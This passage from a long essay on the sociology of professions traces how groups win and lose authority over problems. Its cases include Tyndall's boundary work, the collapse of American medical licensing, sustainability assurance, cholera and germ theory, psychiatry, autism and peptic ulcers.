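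His best example is John Tyndall, a physicist who gave public lectures at the Royal Institution in London when British science had few paid posts. Tyndall's rivals were the clergy and engineers. The clergy had great authority over how people understood nature. When the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid in the early 1870s, clergymen credited the nation's prayers. Tyndall encouraged a proposal that the country pray for the patients of one hospital so that investigators could compare its death rate before and after, but nobody carried it out. Engineers were rivals because many Britons believed that practical men had invented the steam engine and the telegraph without help from science. Tyndall described science as factual and useful when he argued against the clergy, but as abstract theory pursued for its own sake when he argued against the engineers.

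Gieryn identified three purposes for which professions do this work. One is expansion into a rival's territory, as with Tyndall. Another is monopoly, which requires defining some would-be members as outsiders. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, George Combe taught phrenology, the theory that the shape of the skull reveals a person's mental faculties, and invited ordinary people to confirm it for themselves. The city's anatomists replied that only specialists could judge a scientific claim. Combe failed to get the university's chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section. Physiologists later adopted some phrenological ideas without admitting the phrenologists.

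The remaining purpose is to protect autonomy. In 1982 Reagan administration officials wanted to restrict scientific publication because they feared that the Soviet military was exploiting American research. A National Academy of Sciences panel answered that university research produced basic knowledge, not recipes for making equipment, and that very little of the harmful leakage came from it. The panel also argued that university research was essential to technological and military strength, and hinted that the government should pay for more of it. Gieryn noted that these claims need not conflict, since basic knowledge can become useful over time. But when the panel wanted money, it played down the distinction between basic and practical knowledge that it had used to defend scientists' freedom.

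He did not accuse the scientists of bad faith, since science really is both practical and theoretical and each description was partly true. His account does less to explain why some boundaries hold. The anatomists had professional reasons to exclude Combe, but phrenology was also false, since bumps on the head do not reveal character. It is hard to tell whether an exclusion was justified by looking only at the interests it served.

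### Allies in politics and universities

A persuasive description of a profession's work does not change the law unless politicians have a reason to act on it. Abbott's book had treated the state mainly as an audience, but legislators have their own careers and rivals. In 2005 he extended the theory to account for this, describing professions, politics and universities as separate "ecologies" and looking for links between them. In each ecology, groups compete for positions, and the positions change as the groups fight over them.

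He called one kind of link a hinge, an issue or strategy that brings rewards in two ecologies at once, often for quite different reasons. Medical licensing in nineteenth-century New York was one of his two detailed examples. *Professionals and populists* (Habinek and Haveman, 2019) later followed licensing in every American state up to 1860 and shows how the hinge worked.

New York had given a state medical society the power to license physicians, and the society's founding members all came from Manhattan. In most states with licensing laws, unlicensed healers could not sue patients for unpaid fees, and some states also fined them $5 to $25. These penalties were modest, but they marked one group as official. Its members called themselves "regular" physicians, and their treatments included heavy bleeding and doses of a mercury compound, which sometimes killed people. Their most energetic early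 opponents were the followers of Samuel Thomson, a self-taught healer who used native plants and regarded the regulars' medicines as poison. Homeopaths joined the competition from 1825. Their drugs were often little more than water, but they could show that fewer of their patients died.

Repealing the licensing laws would let these healers compete on equal terms. Politicians in Andrew Jackson's new Democratic Party were campaigning against exclusive privileges, above all those of the Bank of the United States, and a small society of educated doctors with legal powers was another convenient target. In 1833 a New York newspaper called for an end to medicine's "whole machinery of mystification and concealment". Legislators and Thomsonians could both support repeal without agreeing about banks or the healing power of cayenne pepper. New York removed most of its penalties for unlicensed practice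 in 1844.

It was part of a national collapse of medical licensing. Sixteen states, about two-thirds of the total, had licensing laws in 1825, but by the eve of the Civil War regular physicians had kept licensing power only in New Jersey, North Carolina and the District of Columbia. Some laws fell without a political alliance against them. In 1827 Illinois could not find enough physicians willing to serve on its board, and Indiana's board failed three years later for lack of examiners.

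In hindsight, an observer can describe almost any successful alliance as a hinge. Habinek and Haveman made the idea easier to test by predicting that licensing laws were more likely to be repealed where rival healers had built up more authority, mainly through their own medical colleges, and where populist candidates won more support. They concluded that opposition from rival healers and populists could erode a professional monopoly. A profession's legal position therefore depends partly on political events unrelated to how well it does its work.

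Abbott's other example, from England, shows that a hinge can also produce a compromise. In 1858 Parliament established a single register of qualified practitioners and gave them protected status and certain public posts, but did not forbid others from treating the sick.

Abbott's second kind of link is the avatar, in which a group in one ecology tries to plant a copy of itself in another, usually by founding a university department. His examples were computer science, criminal justice, clinical psychology and applied economics. A department of criminal justice appeals to the police because it can give officers degrees and produce research with "police" in the title. But its professors have to compete with sociologists and lawyers for posts, students and grants, and they do so by publishing work that other academics admire. After a generation, the department may have interests of its own and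 be of limited use to the people who wanted it.

### Three new fields of work in Denmark

Most of these examples involve professions that already had a territory to defend. In newer fields, the territory is not yet clear. *Ecologies of boundaries* (Blok, Lindstrøm and colleagues, 2019) compared three such proto-jurisdictions in Denmark. It followed engineers and landscape architects who manage rainwater, doctors and nurses who try to prevent lifestyle diseases, and business economists and management engineers who were competing to advise companies on innovation.

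The researchers chose fields that differed as much as possible. Four of them divided the work, with one on each field and one on the theory connecting them. They studied the period since the 1990s through interviews, short workplace visits and documents from professional associations. In *At søge indsigt på tværs*, Pedersen, Blok and Meilvang describe how they set out to study "jurisdictions" but changed the term to "proto-jurisdictions" because of their fieldwork. They had come to doubt that innovation management was a jurisdiction, and had found that lifestyle prevention was new to doctors too.

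The hospital case concerns a screening programme that Danish public hospitals had introduced within the previous decade. In principle, staff ask every inpatient about smoking, diet, alcohol and exercise and decide whether to recommend help. The programme did not specify which profession should do this. Pedersen (2020), in *Situating Boundary Work*, visited four hospitals in 2017 and 2018 and found that nurses had taken on most of it, including the coordination. They drew up flow charts and carried laminated pocket cards on how to talk to patients about their habits, and doctors did not necessarily have any say in what the cards contained. The nurses also defended the work against healthcare assistants, who ranked below them. When assistants showed interest in doing the screening, a nurse developing one of the flow charts stressed that it required knowledge of diagnoses, and especially of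 patients with several diseases at once.

Nurses gained a good deal of practical control in this way, but Blok still describes their relation to doctors as largely one of subordination. The most likely reason is that doctors already directed treatment where the new task was taken up. A nurse who found early signs of diabetes could advise the patient but could not prescribe a drug. The nurses' most useful outside support came from World Health Organization guidelines, which the Danish state had endorsed. The guidelines gave nurses grounds for saying that prevention mattered and that someone had to do it, but did not change who was in charge of the patient.

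Rainwater work had no such chain of command. As storms grew heavier, Danish cities began to supplement their sewers with parks and streets that can hold water on the surface. An engineer can calculate how much water will arrive and where it will go, but a basin in a public square also has to be a good square when it is dry, so engineers and landscape architects cannot easily finish the job without each other. Their sources of support were also more evenly matched. Engineers had long-standing backing from the state, which worked with them on technical standards, while landscape architects found allies in municipalities that wanted greener cities. Despite depending on each other, the two professions competed for the work as well as cooperating on it, according to *Det proto-jurisdiktionelle sprog* (Meilvang and Blok, 2019).

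Professionals in all three fields adjusted the boundaries of daily tasks, sometimes making them stricter and sometimes letting them loosen. They sought management posts or the support of managers. They also looked for allies in politics and universities, as one would expect from Abbott's later theory. Management engineers, for instance, helped write international standards for innovation and then tried to introduce them into Danish companies and business courses.

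The comparison can't establish why the settlements differed, because the fields also differ in their history, employers, legal rules and professions. Blok presents the project as a way to describe variation, not isolate causes. The hospital evidence is also limited, because 12 of Pedersen's 25 interviews and extended conversations were with nurses and only two were with doctors, who may have seen the pocket cards differently or not noticed them. But the cases do suggest looking at whether one group in a new field can complete the work alone and whether it already gives the other group orders.

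### Who may check a company's emissions?

Large companies now publish figures on their greenhouse-gas emissions, energy use and workforce, and many pay an outside firm to check them, a service accountants call assurance. Under "limited" assurance, the firm states that it found no reason to think the report materially wrong. "Reasonable" assurance takes more work and ends in a positive opinion, as a financial audit does.

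Accounting firms compete for this business with engineering consultancies and certification companies such as DNV, SGS and Bureau Veritas. Both sides have a plausible claim, as a factory's emissions figure shows. In the simplest case, the figure is the amount of fuel burned multiplied by an emission factor for that fuel. Accountants know how to check that the fuel invoices are complete and that nobody altered the total afterwards, while engineers know whether the meter is reliable and whether the factor suits the boiler. In their public boundary work, accountants emphasise independence, scepticism and the fact that regulators inspect their audits (in the United States, since 2002, when the profession lost the right to police its own audits of listed companies). Engineers emphasise that they understand what they are measuring.

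Companies have not settled on either. The International Federation of Accountants, with its American partners, examined about 1,400 large companies in 22 jurisdictions. Among those that published sustainability information for 2019, 51 percent had some of it assured, and accounting firms or their affiliates did 63 percent of the engagements. For 2021, the figures were 64 and 57 percent. Accountants were therefore probably signing more statements while losing market share. The federation represents accountants and so has an interest in the subject, but it is fairly easy to check who signed a published statement.

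The averages combine very different national figures. Accounting firms did the great majority of the work in France, Germany and Italy but only about a tenth of it in the United States. Law explains part of the difference. Italy had required auditors to check such reports since 2017, while American companies could hire anyone. But German companies also mostly chose accountants, even though Germany did not require an outside check. Roger Simnett, Ann Vanstraelen and Wai Fong Chua had found a similar pattern in reports from 31 countries for 2002 to 2004. Companies were more likely to choose an accountant in countries where business traditionally answers to employees and the public as well as to shareholders.

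Studies of assurance quality have not found one group of assurers to be better overall. Brendan O'Dwyer and David Owen examined the assurance statements in reports shortlisted for British and European awards in 2002. Accountants were cautious and concentrated on whether the figures agreed with the company's records, while consultants were more willing to say whether the report as a whole was complete and fair. Paolo Perego's 2009 comparison of statements from companies around the world found that large accounting firms did better on format and procedures, and other assurers did better on recommendations and opinions. Each group scored well on what its training emphasises, so the ranking depends on the weight given to each quality. Both studies graded the published statements without remeasuring emissions, so they do not show whether the emissions figures were correct.

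For years, accountants and certification companies also had separate standards. Certification companies could follow one for verifying greenhouse-gas statements that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2006, and the accountants' international standard-setters issued their own in 2012. ISSA 5000, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board approved in 2024, covers sustainability reports of all kinds and applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. People who are not accountants may use it if they follow rules on ethics and quality management at least as demanding as the accountants' international ones. Engineers can therefore do the work, but on terms written by a financial auditing board. Of the settlements Abbott describes, this comes closest to the one in which a profession controls only the theory, since accountants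 would supply the concepts while others also do the checking.

European Union law leaves much of the choice of assurer to national governments. A 2022 directive requires the companies it covers to obtain limited assurance from a statutory auditor, but it lets each member state admit other accredited firms under equivalent requirements. France admitted them, while Italy kept the work for auditors. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to confine the reporting duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, and they dropped the plan to move from limited to reasonable assurance. These changes left auditors and the other firms with fewer compulsory clients and less work for each client. In the EU's carbon market, by contrast, factories and power stations have needed independent verification of their emissions since 2005, and accredited verifiers, many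 of them certification companies, do the work. An accountant may therefore check emissions for a company's annual report that an engineer also checks for the carbon market.

Other governments have set different rules. Australia gives the task to the company's financial auditor. A California law of 2023 instead requires significant experience with greenhouse-gas emissions, which engineering firms can easily show. But these rules mostly determine who signs. Large accounting firms employ engineers and environmental scientists, and ISSA 5000 allows whoever leads an engagement to rely on experts, so an engineer may well inspect the meter even where only an accountant may sign.

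## What knowledge of causes adds to a claim

An engineer who wants to check a factory's emissions can argue that she knows how the boiler produces them. Physicians used the same kind of argument when they claimed authority over infections and drunkenness. The argument assumes that whoever understands a problem's causes should have authority over it, but "understanding" can mean several things. A group may know only a correlation, that two things occur together. It may know that one causes the other, or also know the mechanism, the steps by which the cause produces its effect. Or it may have an intervention that works, whether or not anyone can explain why.

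### Knowing one thing without the others

Cholera is an intestinal infection that can kill within a day through dehydration. It reached Europe and North America in the early 1830s, and researchers learned about it bit by bit over more than a century afterward.

After the 1849 epidemic, William Farr, the statistician at England's General Register Office, compared cholera death rates across London's districts. The rates fell with height above the Thames, from about 100 per 10,000 people in the lowest districts to fewer than 10 in the highest. Farr blamed foul air near the river. The correlation was real, but height mattered mainly because people on low ground tended to drink dirtier water.

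John Snow, a London physician, came much closer to the cause. In part of south London, two companies had laid pipes along the same streets, so neighbours who breathed the same air drank different water. One company took its water from a stretch of the Thames full of sewage, while the other had moved its intake upstream. In the first seven weeks of the 1854 epidemic, Snow counted 315 cholera deaths for every 10,000 houses on the dirty supply and 37 for every 10,000 on the cleaner one. This was strong evidence that something in the water caused the disease, but Snow could not identify it or show what it did in the body.

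Doctors had known part of the mechanism for twenty years by then. In the winter of 1831–32 William O'Shaughnessy, an Irish doctor, analysed the blood of cholera patients and found that it had lost much of its water and salt. A doctor in Leith then injected salt water into patients' veins, and some who had seemed close to death revived. Many died anyway, and the profession largely dropped the method. These doctors knew how cholera kills but not what causes it. In 1884 the German bacteriologist Robert Koch announced that a comma-shaped bacillus caused the disease. How it did so remained largely unclear until 1959, when S. N. De, working in Calcutta, showed that the bacillus releases a toxin that makes the gut pour out fluid.

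An intervention can also come before knowledge of the cause. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice against scurvy in 1795, more than a century before anyone isolated vitamin C.

### Why causes should win contests

Because the navy did not know what caused scurvy, it could not work out which substitutes for lemon juice would be safe. In the 1860s it switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes, which contain much less vitamin C, and nobody had a reason to object. When scurvy broke out on an Arctic expedition of 1875–76 that had taken lime juice, some doctors decided that tainted meat caused the disease and that juice had never been the real remedy.

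Tuberculosis is a fuller example of what causal knowledge adds to a claim. Physicians had separate names for a wasting disease of the lungs (consumption), swollen glands in the neck and certain diseases of the joints, and they disagreed about whether these were related. In 1882 Koch reported the same bacillus in all of them. A physician could now stain a patient's sputum and look for the bacillus under a microscope, a test that no minister or magistrate could offer. If patients spread the bacillus by coughing and spitting, health officers had a reason to isolate them and disinfect their rooms. The discovery also weakened the old belief that consumption was inherited, since relatives who live together can infect one another.

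In Abbott's terms, one finding had improved diagnosis and given inference a definite basis, and it had also damaged a rival explanation. A metaphor or a clever redescription of the problem rarely does as much, so it seems reasonable to expect the group that finds the cause to win the work.

A profession's claim to a problem is weaker if it knows the cause but has no treatment. In 1890 Koch announced that tuberculin, an extract of the bacillus, could cure early tuberculosis, and patients hurried to Berlin for it. Most of them got no better, and the injections killed some. Physicians kept using tuberculin as a diagnostic test, but they had no effective drug for tuberculosis until the 1940s.

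### Regulars, homeopaths and the count of the dead

American physicians had to fight for authority over cholera for half a century before Koch found the bacillus. The sociologist Owen Whooley (2013), in *Knowledge in the Time of Cholera*, calls this an "epistemic contest", in which physicians and their rivals disagreed about what should count as medical knowledge as well as about the facts. The regular physicians, whose licensing laws were collapsing in the same decades, added opium to their usual treatments of bleeding and mercury. According to History of Vaccines' *Bogey Germs, Cholera, and the Authority of Physicians*, they lost standing because they could not agree on a cause or treatment. Some admitted the failure, including Parkman (1851), who in *An Address, Delivered before the Suffolk District Medical Society* accepted the charge that medicine had been "powerless" to discover what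 cholera was, and added that no other science had done better. The medical journal that reviewed his speech thought he had conceded too much.

Their main rivals were the homeopaths, who followed the German physician Samuel Hahnemann in treating a disease with small doses of a substance that produces similar symptoms in healthy people. They mostly recommended camphor for cholera. They based their claim on the low death rates they reported, so they did not need to know what caused the disease.

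Homeopaths in Cincinnati announced that they had treated 1,116 cholera patients in the 1849 epidemic and lost only 35, two of them Americans and the rest Germans. S. A. Latta, a physician who edited the *Methodist Expositor*, said the report was false. An approving review of Latta's pamphlet *The Cholera in Cincinnati* (1850) describes the quarrel that followed. Latta published the names and addresses of nine Americans who had died in the homeopaths' care. A lawyer and a clergyman defended the homeopaths and cast doubt on three of the nine cases, relying partly on the homeopaths' own word. Latta then named nine more Americans and said he had a list of fifty or sixty Germans.

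If every death Latta alleged was real, the homeopaths' count was badly wrong, but the total would still be about 78, or 7 percent of the patients. Hospitals commonly lost around half of their severe cases. Latta's list may have been incomplete. The homeopaths had probably also counted a great many people with ordinary diarrhoea, and nobody in 1849 had a test that could tell the difference.

A more careful comparison took place in London in 1854, when Benjamin Hall, the president of the General Board of Health, had a standard form printed for recording cases and their treatment. The James Lind Library's *Selective suppression by the medical establishment of unwelcome research findings* explains that hospital staff sorted patients by clinical stage, so that mild diarrhoea did not count as cholera. The city's homeopathic hospital reported 10 deaths among 61 patients with cholera proper, while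 about half of such patients died elsewhere. The physicians who compiled the results left out the homeopaths' figures, though Parliament obtained them anyway. The physicians said that including the figures would give "an unjustifiable sanction to an empirical practice", by which they meant one with no sound theory behind it.

Sixty-one patients are not many, and they may have been stronger or less ill than the others. But if the difference was real, the best explanation is probably that the homeopaths' patients were spared bleeding and mercury, which are dangerous to someone already short of fluid. In that case, the homeopaths were wrong to credit their remedies, and the regulars refused to consider evidence that their own treatments might be harmful.

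Some regular physicians knew how to use such evidence. *Boston in the Time of Cholera*, a talk on medical history, follows Boston students, including Oliver Wendell Holmes, who went to Paris in the 1830s. There, Pierre Louis was comparing groups of patients, and he found that bleeding did much less for pneumonia than most physicians believed, though he had no new theory of the disease. His method was awkward for regular physicians because anyone could use it to challenge them, and homeopaths used it that way.

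Whooley argues that regular physicians turned to organisation because they could not win on the evidence. They founded the American Medical Association in 1847, and its code of ethics forbade members to consult with anyone whose practice rested on an "exclusive dogma". A homeopath's patient therefore could not easily get a second opinion from a regular physician. Bunk's *A Short History of Homeopathy* describes the founding as largely an effort to expel homeopaths, which overstates the case a little, since the founders also wanted to improve the medical schools. But much as Whooley describes, membership became a sign of sound knowledge even though the members could not agree on what they knew.

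### Cleaning New York in 1866

By 1849 most people in medicine thought cholera was "portable" but not contagious, according to Virtual New York. That view was vague enough to justify almost any precaution. When cholera threatened again in 1866, the state legislature gave New York an independent board of health with police powers. Whooley describes its work in BackStory's *Knowledge in the Time of Cholera*, a radio interview about his book. The board's members connected cholera with filth but did not know whether filth produced the disease, harboured it or weakened people's resistance, so they cleaned everything. Their workers removed more than 160,000 tons of manure from vacant lots and cleaned over 6,000 privies. They also closed bone-boiling works, moved tenants out of damp cellars and rounded up the pigs.

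About 600 people died, though the city had feared thousands. When the interviewer asked Whooley whether the board had done the right thing, he answered, "Yes, but they didn't know it." Draining cesspools protected the water, but this was a small part of a programme aimed mostly at smells.

It is hard to say how much the cleaning helped. St Louis, which had no such board, lost about 3,500 people the same year. But New York also had piped water from the Croton River, and the board's officers disinfected the homes and belongings of the sick. Any of these could have saved lives.

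The public credited the board, and other cities copied it. Physicians gained less from this than one might expect. Four of the board's nine members were police commissioners, and its first president was a leather merchant. If filth was the problem, removing it required carts and the power to enter property, and medical training was of limited use.

### How a bacillus became an institution

If finding the cause of a disease gave a profession authority over it, Koch's announcement of a cholera microbe should have changed who had authority over cholera. P. P. Wells, who practised in Brooklyn, thought it changed nothing. In *Cholera, Snake-bite and Their Lessons*, an 1884 article in a homeopathic journal, he pointed out that cholera was killing people exactly as before. Hahnemann had looked for a cure and found one, he wrote, "while the microscope only found microbes". Wells also argued that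 germs could not have spread across India against the monsoon wind, a bad argument because travellers and rivers could have carried them.

But Wells made one good objection, that Koch's discovery of the bacillus in the excreta of cholera patients did not show that it made them ill. Koch had more evidence than Wells allowed, but he could not produce cholera in animals with a pure culture, as his own standards of proof required. In 1892 the Munich hygienist Max von Pettenkofer drank a culture of the bacillus and suffered nothing worse than diarrhoea. Scientists with good microscopes also doubted that the bacillus caused cholera. *D. D. Cunningham and the Aetiology of Cholera in British India, 1869–1897* describes a laboratory researcher who repeatedly rejected the bacillus, until opinion settled in Koch's favour around 1900. The Italian anatomist Filippo Pacini had described the same organism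 in 1854, but he could not grow it in culture, and almost nobody noticed.

Koch's discovery immediately gave officials a test for cholera. In 1887 the federal government opened a laboratory on Staten Island to study infectious disease. Luiggi recounts in *One-Man NIH, 1887* that its entire staff was Joseph Kinyoun, a 27-year-old physician. He could grow bacteria from a sick immigrant and say whether the man had cholera, which nobody in Cincinnati had been able to do. In 1892, with cholera raging in Hamburg and ships on their way, New York City hurriedly set up its own bacteriological laboratory. These tests were useful in the harbour whatever the public thought of germs, but they gave more authority to health departments and laboratory workers than to family doctors, who could not carry them out.

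Whooley emphasizes the source of laboratory funding. Regular physicians had not done well in the legislatures, where homeopaths had friends, but they found private donors easier to persuade. Frederick Gates, the Baptist minister who managed John D. Rockefeller's philanthropy, read a leading medical textbook in 1897 and noticed how few diseases physicians could cure. He saw this as a reason to pay for research because he believed that bacteriology would eventually succeed. Although Rockefeller himself preferred homeopathic doctors, the result was the Rockefeller Institute. *A History of the Rockefeller Institute* (Corner, 1964) begins its account in 1901.

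As Whooley describes, physicians had the cholera bacillus, laboratories and money before they had a good treatment for the disease, but this sequence does not hold for bacteriology in general. Louis Pasteur's rabies vaccine was famous in America by the end of 1885, when newspaper readers paid to send four bitten boys from Newark to Paris. Diphtheria antitoxin followed in 1894 and roughly halved the death rate in a Paris children's hospital. Donors who expected cures from laboratories in 1901 had therefore already seen a few. Bert Hansen's chapter in *Creating a Tradition* (Stapleton 2004) uses pictures from the period to show how popular such discoveries were with the American public.

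### Nervous troubles without an agreed cause

By the 1930s psychiatrists had largely taken over the problem of everyday unhappiness from the clergy, though no laboratory ever found a common cause for it. Abbott devotes a chapter of *The System of Professions* to this contest, which neurologists entered before psychiatrists did.

In 1869 the neurologist George Beard gave the name "neurasthenia" to a mixture of exhaustion, worry, headaches and indigestion. His book *American Nervousness* (1881) blamed modern life, including the telegraph, newspapers and women's education, for using up people's limited supply of nervous force. Nobody could measure nervous force, but the idea explained a private misery as a disease of the nerves and suggested treatments. Beard applied electric currents. Silas Weir Mitchell of Philadelphia put patients to bed for weeks, kept them away from their families and fed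 them heavily.

The clergy tried to fight back. In 1906 Elwood Worcester, the rector of Emmanuel Church in Boston, opened a clinic where physicians examined patients and ministers then treated them with talk and suggestion. Churches elsewhere copied it, and many doctors complained that clergymen were practising medicine. Meanwhile, psychiatrists were moving out of the asylums. Adolf Meyer, the most influential of them, attributed mental trouble to a person's whole history of habits and circumstances, while Sigmund Freud, who lectured in Massachusetts in 1909, attributed it to unconscious conflict. Beard, Meyer and Freud could not all have been right, and none of them had a test for the cause he proposed.

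Psychiatrists' theories were still useful in the contest with the clergy because they let psychiatrists give the same kind of explanation for a sleepless clerk and a patient in an asylum. Psychiatrists also had medical licences and posts in hospitals and courts. Ministers had much to say about sin and consolation but little general theory of why a particular parishioner could not sleep. From the 1920s, theology students trained in mental hospitals and learned to describe parishioners in psychiatric terms, which is what Abbott means when he says that the clergy surrendered.

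Later evidence casts doubt on the argument, which a defender of causal knowledge might make, that patients improved because psychiatrists had grasped some truth about the mind. Trials comparing psychotherapies based on different theories have often found that they work about equally well, though researchers dispute how widely this holds. If they do, a patient's recovery is weak evidence that the therapist's theory was correct.

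Psychiatry had one clear discovery of a cause in these years, and it helped medicine as a whole but took work away from psychiatrists. General paresis, a fatal form of insanity, accounted for a considerable share of asylum patients. In 1913 Hideyo Noguchi of the Rockefeller Institute and J. W. Moore found the syphilis organism in the brains of people who had died of paresis. Once penicillin became available in the 1940s, other physicians could cure syphilis before it reached the brain, and psychiatrists had few cases of paresis left to treat.

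### Autism and the network of expertise

Parents and therapists gained much of the authority over autism, though nobody had found its cause. The psychiatrist Leo Kanner described the condition in 1943, based on eleven children who seemed shut off from other people. In the 1950s and 1960s, many clinicians blamed autism on cold mothers. Bruno Bettelheim, who ran a school for disturbed children in Chicago, popularized this view, which gave him a reason to keep the children apart from their parents.

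Autism diagnoses were rare until late in the twentieth century and then rose steeply. Gil Eyal tried to explain the rise in "For a Sociology of Expertise" (2013). He distinguished experts, the people with a recognised claim to a task, from expertise, which is whatever it takes to get the task done. Expertise can include questionnaires, concepts, classrooms and untrained people as well as professionals, and Eyal calls the whole arrangement a network of expertise. Abbott would ask which profession controlled autism, whereas Eyal asked what had to be in place before anyone could find and treat so many autistic children.

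His answer starts with the closing of institutions for people with intellectual disabilities. According to a summary in The Society Pages, doctors had labelled many children "mentally retarded" and separated them from their families. A finer diagnosis would have made little difference to how these children lived. From the 1970s, more of them grew up at home and went to local therapists and special classes. It now mattered a good deal whether a child could learn to speak or had trouble with other people, and parents were the ones who saw the child all day.

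Several people made use of what parents knew. Bernard Rimland, a psychologist with an autistic son, argued in 1964 that autism was biological, and he put a checklist in his book for parents to complete and return. Eric Schopler's programme in North Carolina treated parents as "co-therapists". Ivar Lovaas, a psychologist in Los Angeles, taught children by rewarding small steps in behaviour and trained parents and students to do the same for many hours a week. His method did not depend on any theory of what caused autism. In 1987 he reported that 9 of 19 young children who received intensive treatment reached normal IQ scores and passed first grade in ordinary classes, against 1 of 40 in comparison groups. He had not assigned the children at random, and later studies mostly found smaller gains.

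A profession in Abbott's sense would have tried to keep such methods to itself. Eyal thinks this network gained power through what he calls generosity, because every parent who learned to use the checklist or the teaching method extended the network's reach. A Times Higher Education review of *The Autism Matrix*, an earlier book by Eyal and colleagues, slightly overstates the result when it describes the "dethroning of psychiatry by parent-backed alternatives". Psychiatrists still write the official criteria, and a family usually needs a physician's or psychologist's signature to obtain services.

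The same reviewer calls the book's explanation of the rise in diagnoses controversial but finds significant evidence for it. School records fit it fairly well. Paul Shattuck found that the proportion of American children in special education for autism rose from 0.6 to 3.1 per 1,000 between 1994 and 2003, while the categories of mental retardation and learning disabilities shrank by more than that. But these totals don't show whether the same children moved from one label to another. Marissa King and Peter Bearman followed individual records in California and attributed only about a quarter of the increase there to changes in diagnosis.

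Causal knowledge did play one part in this history, by discrediting the false theory that cold mothers caused autism. A therapist who believed that theory was unlikely to accept a mother as a colleague. In 1977 Susan Folstein and Michael Rutter reported on 21 pairs of twins in which at least one twin was autistic. Both twins were autistic in 4 of the 11 identical pairs but in none of the 10 fraternal pairs. The sample was tiny, but the difference suggested that autism was inherited. Still, Rimland and the parents' associations had already been at work for over a decade, so they can't have needed the twin study to begin.

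An open network can also spread mistakes. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, based on a study of 12 children. Many parents believed it, and Rimland came to suspect vaccines too. Large studies found no link, and the *Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010. A profession with firmer control might have rejected the idea sooner, but a profession with firm control had earlier blamed mothers for their children's autism.

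### Would a false theory have done as well?

Many scientists, and some historians, find accounts like Whooley's perverse. Cholera does come from a bacillus, and they think this is the main reason the people who said so ended up in charge. Salon's *The battle for medicine's soul* (2014) gives the conventional history, in which knowledge of the body finally became good enough to change daily practice, and healing moved from the home to trained experts in hospitals. Whooley rejects this as a "truth-wins-out" story. Many sociologists of science follow David Bloor's 1976 rule of explaining true and false beliefs by the same kinds of causes. The rule stops historians from assuming that a theory's truth was obvious to everyone at the time, and in 1884 it was not obvious to everyone that a bacillus caused cholera.

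The best reply to the sociologists is that later events keep supporting a true theory in ways its supporters did not arrange. In 1892 cholera killed more than 8,000 people in Hamburg, which drank unfiltered water from the Elbe. Neighbouring Altona drew its water from the same river, downstream of Hamburg's sewers, but filtered it, and only a few hundred people died there. The two cities shared the same air, so no amount of philanthropy could have produced this difference as evidence for the theory that foul air caused cholera.

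Homeopaths also had institutions in America, including hospitals and, in the late 1890s, about twenty medical colleges. They had rich patients and seats on many of the new state licensing boards. Many of the colleges added bacteriology to the curriculum, and their graduates increasingly practised like other doctors. *Making Friends for Pure Homeopathy* records how quickly the schools and hospitals then declined. Money and the American Medical Association's pressure for higher standards sped up the decline. But when Australia's medical research council reviewed the trials in 2015, it found no condition for which there was reliable evidence that homeopathy worked. Even with their own equivalent of the Rockefeller Institute, homeopaths would be unlikely to have discovered an antitoxin.

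This reply seems right about the theory, but it does not settle who should have authority over the disease, because people outside medicine could use the theory too. In Massachusetts, engineers and biologists used bacteriology to design a sand filter for the city of Lawrence in 1893, and deaths from typhoid, which also spreads in water, fell sharply. They had at least as good a claim as physicians to have put the germ theory into practice. In *Are We to Have Cholera in the United States in 1885?*, Wells had already proposed a division of labour that hardly depended on the cause. He gave quarantine to the national government and sanitation to the cities, and left doctors to find and give preventive medicines. Koch's discovery made quarantine and sanitation more effective, but at first it did not help doctors with preventive medicines.

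An occupation can therefore win a problem without knowing its cause, as the psychiatrists showed, and Koch's first sixteen years suggest that knowing the cause is not enough to win it. Such knowledge can be useful before institutions accept it. Kinyoun's test could identify cholera while good scientists were still arguing about the bacillus, and Altona's filters protected people who had never heard of the bacillus. But institutions decide which occupation benefits from the knowledge by choosing whom to pay, license and put in charge.

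Knowing the mechanism can even reduce the need for a profession. By the 1960s, physiologists knew that the gut absorbs salt and water much better when sugar is present, and that cholera doesn't stop this process, so patients could replace most of the lost fluid by drinking. In 1971 the physician Dilip Mahalanabis ran out of intravenous fluid in a camp for refugees from the war in East Pakistan. He had his staff mix salt, glucose and water in drums, and relatives gave it to the sick by the cup. With this treatment, the death rate among the camp's cholera patients fell from about 30 percent to less than 4 percent.

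## How authority over a problem is lost

When relatives in Mahalanabis's camp began treating cholera patients, the doctors handed over a task but lost very little authority. They had chosen the treatment, people still accepted their explanation of the disease, and nobody disputed their right to practise. A profession can lose any of these separately. Other people may stop accepting its explanation of a problem, take over the work, or remove the profession's legal right to do it. It can also keep all three and lose only its freedom from outside supervision.

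### Ulcers without surgeons

A peptic ulcer is an open sore in the lining of the stomach or the duodenum, the part of the gut just below it. In 1956 a British doctor complained of "such a clamour of contestants for cure" that patients could not get a clear answer. *The gut–brain axis*, a history that quotes him, describes surgeons, physicians and psychologists criticising one another's treatments as ineffective. Physicians had antacids and sedatives, which did not work very well. Surgeons could remove part of the stomach or cut the vagus nerve, which stimulates it to produce acid. According to *Inhibiting the proton pump*, these operations often succeeded but could cause lasting digestive trouble or new ulcers.

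Doctors who practised psychosomatic medicine looked for the origins of bodily illness, including ulcers, in the mind. In 1934 the psychoanalyst Franz Alexander attributed ulcers to unconscious wishes, such as a wish to be fed, and *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* describes how later writers proposed an "ulcer type" of person. Joseph Brady's "executive monkey" experiment, described in *Restoring Psychology's Role in Peptic Ulcer*, made the idea famous in 1958. Brady paired monkeys and gave both electric shocks unless one, the executive, kept pressing a lever. Only the executives developed ulcers. But Brady had picked the fastest lever-pressers as executives, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

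Cimetidine, a drug that blocks one of the signals for the stomach to make acid, went on sale in Britain in November 1976 and in the United States the following August. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, used national hospital data to count the two main ulcer operations. Surgeons performed about 96,600 in 1977 and 68,900 in 1978 (a patient who had both counts twice). The 1978 figure was about 26,000 below the earlier trend, although the shortfall was only 11,000 in a second set of hospital records. Abdominal surgery in general did not decline, so surgeons had not simply become more cautious about operating.

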